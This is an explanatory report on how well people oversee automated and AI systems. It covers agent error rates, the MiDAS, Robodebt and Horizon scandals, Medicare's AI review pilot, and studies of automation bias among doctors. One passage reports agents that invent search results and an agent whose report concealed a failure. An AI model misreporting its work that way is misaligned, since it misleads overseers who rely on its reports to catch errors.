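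Reviewing every step would also use up most of the time that the agent saves. It is quicker to check the work only after step 25 and at the end. Suppose that each check detects 80% of the faulty halves and never raises a false alarm, and that the agent then redoes the faulty half once. The job then succeeds 84% of the time. With a single check at the end, and a repeat of all 50 steps whenever it finds an error, the job succeeds 80% of the time. The early check also helps when some steps are irreversible, because it can catch an error in step 3 before the agent makes a payment at step 40.

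These figures assume that the outcome of a second attempt is independent of the first. The same agent may well repeat its error, so the second attempt may need a different model or a person.

The formula is also too pessimistic for some work, because many errors do no harm and agents sometimes notice their own. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did about as well on projects that had taken freelancers many hours as on quick ones, although the formula implies that longer projects should fail more often. The Center for AI Safety explains that models can finish hours of coding in minutes but can't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music. Human working time is evidently a poor measure of how many risky steps a project has for an AI. Among jobs of the same kind, more steps should still mean more chances to go wrong.

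A mistake can also affect later steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent a search result or use a program with the wrong settings, then base the rest of the plan on the error. They cite cases in which an agent's report concealed a failure, and argue that people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing only the final output. A midway check should therefore compare the agent's work with the original documents and the bank or database records, not with the agent's summary.

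### Michigan's fraud accusations

An error can last for years if an organisation lets a computer's decision take effect automatically and treats it as correct until the person it harms disproves it. This happened at Michigan's unemployment agency, Australia's welfare department and the British Post Office. All three used conventional software that followed rules written by people, so their failures show the risk of presuming that a computer is right but don't show how accurate modern AI is.

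Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, going back as far as six years. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had worked in January, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden March wages.

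When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped using when their benefits ended. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days was found guilty by default. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

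The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases without human involvement, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The state had falsely accused roughly 44,000 people in total. The error rate in the cases involving staff suggests that having a human in the process is not enough to make it reliable, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

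The state was supposed to prove fraud, but in practice the accused had to show that they hadn't committed it, often with old pay records. They had 30 days to appeal, and that deadline had often passed by the time they heard of the accusation. Many first learned of it when they found money missing from their wages. The agency also had fewer people to answer the phone.

Michigan stopped using MiDAS alone to make fraud findings in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court, and it later refunded about $21 million. When claimants sued the state for compensation, it argued that they had missed the deadline, which it counted from the date it sent the notices. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the deadline ran from when the state took their money, and in 2022 that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that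 year, nine years after MiDAS began.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks, but the tax office's records showed only what they had earned over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015, the department divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every two-week period.

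Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. They earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would have counted that average as undeclared income for every fortnight they were on benefits, and calculated a debt. This method gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, which people who go on and off benefits seldom have.

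Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. Automation let the department send about 20,000 letters a week, but it left recipients to find the payslips themselves. Some payslips were more than five years old, and the employers might no longer exist. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the department used the average. Many also had to pay a 10% recovery fee.

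The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. In 2022 and 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving such debts. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its report.

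Departmental lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging income like this would not comply with the law. The department went ahead without changing the law, and the Royal Commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept sending letters. It did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal's decisions at that level were private, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

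The scheme ended only when a case reached the Federal Court. In November 2019, shortly before a hearing on Deanna Amato's debt, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averages alone that month, and in 2020 it promised refunds. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

An accuracy test would have quickly exposed Robodebt's errors. The department already had thousands of older cases in which staff had obtained the real payslips, and it could have checked the results of income averaging against them.

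### The Post Office's missing money

British post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. Software faults sometimes made a branch appear to be short of cash. One fault, which Fujitsu took years to fix, could make Horizon record a transfer of money within a branch twice.

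The sub-postmasters' contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. The Post Office treated nearly any shortfall as such a loss, so sub-postmasters had to pay it or show that the computer was wrong. They couldn't show that, because Fujitsu held the detailed records. Criminal courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and a defendant without access to the records had little chance of finding any.

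Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, false accounting or fraud. The Post Office, the supposed victim, had investigated the cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Many other sub-postmasters paid thousands of pounds they didn't owe, and some lost their homes. In its first report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

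For years, Post Office helpline staff told many sub-postmasters who rang that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. The Post Office also falsely denied that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. In 2013 a lawyer advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to mention faults he knew about when he testified for the prosecution. The people his testimony had helped convict did not see that advice until 2020.

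The truth came out mainly because 555 sub-postmasters sued together. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the first version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust" and that its faults could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, but others had to wait until a television drama caused a public outcry in January 2024. That May, almost 25 years after Horizon was introduced, Parliament passed a law to cancel hundreds of convictions at once.

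Horizon probably got most of its accounts right, since thousands of branches balanced them every week. Its low error rate made the victims less credible. A court told that a system handles millions of transactions without trouble will tend to blame the person at the till, and a very accurate AI could make the people it fails just as hard to believe.

### Medicare's AI reviewers

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatment without approving it first. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, steroid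 injections for back pain and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

A doctor in those states can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under the pilot's rules, software may help with every review, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a treatment doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The rules don't require this for approvals, which can take effect by default without a clinician's sign-off. This division of work is sensible if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, and it is the reverse of what Michigan did.

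A doctor whose request fails can correct and resubmit it as often as they like, or discuss it with a clinician at the company, but cannot formally appeal at that stage. To appeal, the doctor first has to provide the treatment anyway and have Medicare refuse the claim, so somebody must risk having to pay for it. The right to appeal may therefore be of little use to a patient who needs a costly implant.

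Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, illustrate how such a system can perform. Its insurers have long required prior approval. In 2024 they refused 7.7% of about 53 million requests, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

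People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some won just by sending a missing document, so the 80% success rate on appeal doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were mistaken. Appeals reversed only about 9% of all refusals, but nobody re-examined the 88.5% that went unchallenged. Some of those patients had probably asked for treatment they didn't need. Others may have been too ill or discouraged to continue, as many people in Michigan and Australia were.

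Patients' advocates, doctors' groups and members of Congress objected to WISeR before it started. They complained that it would bring to traditional Medicare the delays that many people had chosen it to avoid, and that people in pain would have to wait while their doctors did paperwork. Their main complaint was about how Medicare pays the companies. They get a share of what it saves when they turn down a treatment, so a company earns more if it refuses more. In November 2025 a group of House Democrats introduced a bill to stop the pilot.

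The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, replies that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers and that clinicians, not machines, decide whether to refuse a request. The agency has excluded emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay. It also adjusts the companies' pay based on the quality and speed of their reviews, and plans to exempt doctors whose requests are nearly always approved. As evidence of waste, it cites Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which grew from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024.

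That increase is far too large for medical need to explain, which makes a strong case for reviewing skin substitutes. The case is much weaker for back injections or knee surgery, where patients' needs vary and a reviewer can more easily be wrong. Under the payment rule, a company also loses its share of the saving if it wrongly approves a treatment, but gets paid if it wrongly refuses one and the patient gives up. Medicare would find that mistake only by re-examining refusals that nobody challenged.

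## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in several experiments doctors corrected fewer than half. Reviewers also reject correct advice, and in one study they did so more than a fifth of the time when the AI was right. How often they catch a mistake depends a lot on the kind of mistake. Doctors who checked AI-written discharge documents removed most of the invented statements but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

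### Automation bias and complacency

Pilots relied on automation long before doctors did, so much of the early research on human checking took place in flight simulators. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

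The experiment showed both forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. Professionals make both kinds of error. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire. They shut the engine down even though the other expected signs of fire were absent, and most later remembered seeing at least one of those signs. *Black Box Warning* recounts Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, automation bias is more likely when people are busy, short of time, facing a complex task or confident in the system.

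Complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers three flight tasks at once and automated one, monitoring engine gauges. The volunteers missed many of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but caught far more when its reliability alternated between high and low. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency may therefore be partly a reasonable way to divide limited attention, since people with three tasks will neglect the one that seems to need the least attention. A clerk who approves AI-drafted letters between phone calls has to divide attention in much the same way.

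Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions to verify the system's output prevented automation bias. Two-person crews made about as many errors from automation bias as people working alone.

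### Why is a reliable system harder to supervise?

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day. If 5% of them are wrong, the reviewer encounters five errors a day, but if 0.5% are wrong, only one every two days. At the lower rate, there is one error in about 200 outputs, which take more than three hours to check at a minute each.

AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. Reviewers of a good system get little practice at recognising its errors, and rare errors, like rare cancers, are easier to miss. Reviewers also seldom learn about the errors they miss, so someone who approves everything without reading it can appear to have a perfect record for weeks.

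The reviewer's manager also has trouble measuring the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer encounters about 110 errors in a working year, enough to estimate the catch rate only to within about ten percentage points. Even that estimate requires someone else to find the errors the reviewer missed, unless the employer plants test errors.

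A more accurate system can be worth having even if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong, but only 40% when 0.5% are wrong. The share of outputs that remain wrong after review falls from 1% to 0.3%. But an employer who assumed that reviewers still caught 80% of errors would expect 0.1%, a third of the actual rate.

### Experiments with wrong advice

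Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
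| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment had no readings without AI, so the figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Part of the gap in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions reflects help from the correct ones. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez (2026) reviews this and similar experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that they don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

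Experience also seemed to help in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases. More advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias, though only 20 residents took part.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A fairly accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased AI, which for instance diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

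Some clinicians saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI. A map that highlighted irrelevant areas should have warned them that something was wrong. The biased AI still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. This was slightly less than the drop without heat maps, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI systems could be biased in this way, which raises the question of whether training would help.

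### The trial of AI-trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary references. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trained doctor should have been able to identify these errors.

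The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, with findings for and against each, then chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, so a physician with the wrong final diagnosis could still get credit for sound reasoning. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

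| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives a plausible range of 8 to 20 points for the drop in reasoning scores. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably larger. It would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

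The physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course helped. The physicians also had an average of only 12.5 minutes per case and no patient to examine. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, but it is unclear which way this biased the result. Physicians might grow suspicious after spotting one error, whereas they might hardly check a more reliable system at all.

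Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor may also reach the wrong diagnosis after reading a false statement in a referral letter or hearing one from a colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is a good one, because the trial did not compare ChatGPT's errors with the same errors from another source. Some evidence also supports it. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays and told them that it came from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse whichever source they believed it came from.

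For a hospital that relies on sign-off, the physicians' failure to reject the errors matters more than the psychological term for it, but the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. If physicians trust machines too much, warning them about AI may help. If any plausible suggestion can mislead them, having them form their own view before they see one may work better.

### When citations make errors convincing

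Many medical AI tools now cite their sources so that doctors can check the answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study from August, tested how doctors use such citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps.

1. The physician answered the question alone.
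2. The physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers, and judged whether each passage it cited supported that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Yet according to the study's counts, they ended up with the right answer in only 31 of the 92 cases (34%) where CORA was wrong. In 48 of those 92 cases, the physician had chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's; they kept it in 31 and gave it up in 17, or about a third. In the other 44, the physician was also wrong at first and never reached the right answer, so review caught CORA's mistakes only when the physician already had the right answer.

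Physicians followed CORA's advice much more often when they judged that a citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one citation seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. When CORA was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer accepted the correct one in 93 of 121 cases if a citation seemed to support it, but in only 17 of 50 if none did.

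Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors may mistake a relevant citation for proof, since a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing evidence that supports the answer. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been subtler errors, which would have misled more physicians even without citations. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those whom the answer had already convinced may have been more generous. The percentages are also imprecise, because there were only 48 cases in which a physician started out right and CORA was wrong.

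### Errors in real records

Experiments may make doctors look worse than they are, because no patient depends on the answer. The evidence from real records is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms on which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs, but they caught a much higher share of errors than doctors did in the experiments. An electrocardiogram may be easier to check than a difficult diagnosis, because the evidence is on the same page as the software's conclusion.

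*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model and then checked by a doctor. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing, but their edits fixed some kinds of error better than others.

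| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no basis in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A doctor who has just seen the child may notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something a colleague did write and can look normal, so the doctor has to notice that the words are wrong in this case or check the original note. Reviewers judged none of the errors in the final medical records seriously consequential, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. However, with only 58 AI drafts from one department, serious errors could have been too rare to appear.

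The trial also shows why the number of edits is a poor measure of oversight. A manager who saw that doctors had changed 83% of the drafts might conclude that they were checking carefully, although they had left 20 of the 44 errors in place. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that remain.

Asking doctors which errors they found doesn't show how many they missed. In a pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI-written summaries of their patients' stays and gave feedback on 100 of them. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The researchers describe the omissions as identifiable during review, but the 25% includes only summaries in which doctors noticed an omission.

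Sometimes a reviewer notices the error and it gets through anyway. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* describes a London man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An AI-generated summary in his record said he had chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City." A staff member responsible for summarising records had spotted problems in the draft, but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The man learned of the mistake in 2025 after he was invited to diabetic eye screening. The NHS called this a one-off case of human error, but a system that lets someone save a rejected draft by accident will probably produce more such cases.

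Other evidence suggests that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy what AI tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. An analysis of the doctors' notes could not identify which came from doctors who had received one. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they had relied on it.

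### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also do harm by distrusting the machine when it is right. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) measured both this and automation bias in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, who had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection or had fluid behind the eardrum. The participants then saw the same pictures in a different order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up the advice so that it was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three.

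Participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the made-up AI was right 86% of the time. As a group, they trusted it both too little and too much. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they still answered wrongly in 746 of 1,530 cases (49%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%).

Participants gave up 174 right answers after wrong advice from the AI, but some of these switches were probably due to inconsistency rather than the advice. In 284 of 3,132 cases (9%), participants who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer even though the AI agreed with their original one.

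The studies' counts also give a wrongful override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that ended as wrong answers.

| | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 31 of 92 (34%) | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Hedman and colleagues | 192 of 777 (25%) | 1,030 of 4,662 (22%) |

In both studies the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so most of the overrides were wrong first answers that they didn't change. A reviewer who starts with the AI's draft might change fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors.

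Clinicians ignored many of the red alerts in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, and they ignore good advice in other settings too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians with access may have distrusted the model, while others may not have known how to question it or may have stopped reading once it agreed with them.

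Doctors sometimes have good reason to overrule an AI. They may have seen something that is missing from the record, or learned from past false alarms that the system's warnings are often exaggerated. But in a particular case, neither the doctor's judgment nor the AI's output can show in advance which of them is right.

### Which remedies help?

A good remedy would make reviewers more sceptical of AI advice only when it is wrong. Telling them to trust AI less would not do this, because they would also reject more correct advice.

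Qazi's group has since tested a more selective warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, but this time for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation, showing its average accuracy rating from three language models of different families.

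Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, but the published summary doesn't give separate results for right and wrong advice, so the gain could have come from rejecting errors, accepting correct advice more readily, or both. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked.

The traffic light is more than a psychological nudge, since it shows the physician three other models' assessments of the advice. It can help only if those models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has planted in otherwise sound advice but miss one that a language model made itself, because different models can make the same mistakes. If so, the light would be green for wrong advice, and physicians might trust that advice more than they would have without the light. A trial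 using errors that ChatGPT made itself would be a better test.

A system can also report how confident it is in each prediction. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) showed volunteers an AI's predictions of people's incomes, with or without a confidence score. Volunteers who saw the scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. One likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the volunteers and the AI, so the volunteers could do little better when they took over. Confidence scores should be more useful where reviewers have information the system lacks. The scores also have to be accurate, because a high score on a wrong prediction gives reviewers a reason not to check it.

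Explanations other than the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment also have a poor record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations made people trust a language model's answers more, even when the researchers had picked them at random. An explanation is most likely to help if checking it is quicker than redoing the task. A link to the exact line of a lab report meets that standard, but a long, plausible argument for a diagnosis usually doesn't. Chanda and colleagues propose that systems flag weak search results and show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject, but nobody has yet tested these ideas on physicians.

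Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that its suggestion doesn't shape their first impression. This would help even if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that any wrong information misleads doctors. In an experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people think for themselves, for example by answering first, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than giving them explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could make those designs hard to introduce at work.

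In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to make people defend their answers, including the wrong ones. The physicians in Chanda's study and the participants in Hedman's all answered first, yet wrong advice still misled many of them. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first helped.

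Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer also removes most of the time AI saves, because they have to do the whole task. A radiology department might accept that for the small share of scans where a miss would be most dangerous. It would defeat the purpose for an accounts office that bought software so staff could stop reading every invoice.

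## When does a human reviewer improve the result, and when does review make it worse?

Review improves the result only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. A more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that the reviewer might change to wrong ones, so the same reviewer can improve a weak system's results and worsen a strong one's. Across hundreds of experiments, people working with AI have on average done better than people working without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

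### The break-even condition

Whether review helps depends on the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and the reviewer's wrongful override rate (w). The errors that remain after review are the AI's mistakes that the reviewer missed, e(1 − c), plus the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)w:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if

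ec > (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs and spoils 1% of the correct ones.

| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs spoiled | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 19% |
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 50 | About 100 | Impossible |

Review improves the result when the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the AI's correct answers. If the AI's error rate is 5%, review helps once the reviewer catches more than 19% of the mistakes. If the error rate is 0.5%, review makes the result worse at any catch rate, because in 10,000 cases even a reviewer who corrected all 50 of the AI's mistakes would introduce about 100 new ones.

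Review improves the result when c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, the odds that the AI is right. Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and w is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one, and at 0.5%, more than 199 times as likely. If c and w stay the same as the AI improves, review makes the result worse once the error rate falls below w/(c + w).

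Few studies report enough to calculate both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. If people who already agreed with the AI kept their answers, the published averages imply a catch rate of about 45% and a wrongful override rate of about 18%. The table compares these rates with those from the dermatology and eardrum studies by Chanda, Hedman and colleagues.

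| Study | c/w | Review does harm if the AI's error rate is below | AI's actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | 2.5 | 29% | 23% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 3.2 | 24% | 12.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 1.1 | 47% | 14% |

In all three studies, using the AI's answers unchanged would have produced fewer errors. But many of the "overrides" were first answers that participants never changed, so these studies don't provide a usable value of w for an office where people sign off on finished drafts.

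A reviewer who notices a mistake may also not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right.

Both rates may change as a system improves. Reviewers who come to trust it will probably change fewer outputs, whether right or wrong, and if c and w fall in proportion, the break-even point stays the same. Employers may also struggle to keep people checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output. When the AI is nearly always right, careful checking hardly affects that accuracy, so the employer has to offer ever larger rewards to keep the worker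 checking. The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If they sometimes did, reviewing a very accurate system would be worth even less to the employer.

### When some errors do more harm

Counting errors treats a misspelt name and a fatal dose as equal. Let a be the average harm of the mistakes that the reviewer catches, and b the average harm of those they introduce. Review then reduces harm if

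eca > (1 − e)wb

Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 outputs (0.5%), and a reviewer catches 25 of them but introduces about 100 new ones by changing correct outputs. Review improves the result if the mistakes caught are, on average, more than four times as harmful as those introduced.

Review can reduce harm even when it adds more errors than it removes. Suppose 10 of the AI's 50 mistakes are severe and 40 are mild, and count a severe harm as 24 mild ones, as the NOHARM benchmark does. Without review, the total harm is 280. A reviewer who catches 8 severe mistakes and 17 mild ones, but introduces 100 mild ones, raises the number of errors from 50 to 125 and lowers the harm to 171, a 39% reduction. But this depends on nearly all the new errors being mild. If five of the 100 are severe, the total harm is 286, slightly more than without review.

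The benefit of human review depends on the harm a reviewer's mistakes can cause. In cancer screening, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI's clearance of a patient usually causes an unnecessary appointment, but a doctor who overrules a correct AI prescription can cause serious injury. A hospital could reduce that risk by letting reviewers hold a prescription and ask a colleague, but not change it on their own.

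### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Medical organisations generally hold that AI should support doctors, not replace their judgement. The physician Robert Wachter predicts that the best care will come from doctors with AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagreed in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to become better than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also expect it to be ready for some real clinical work by 2030.

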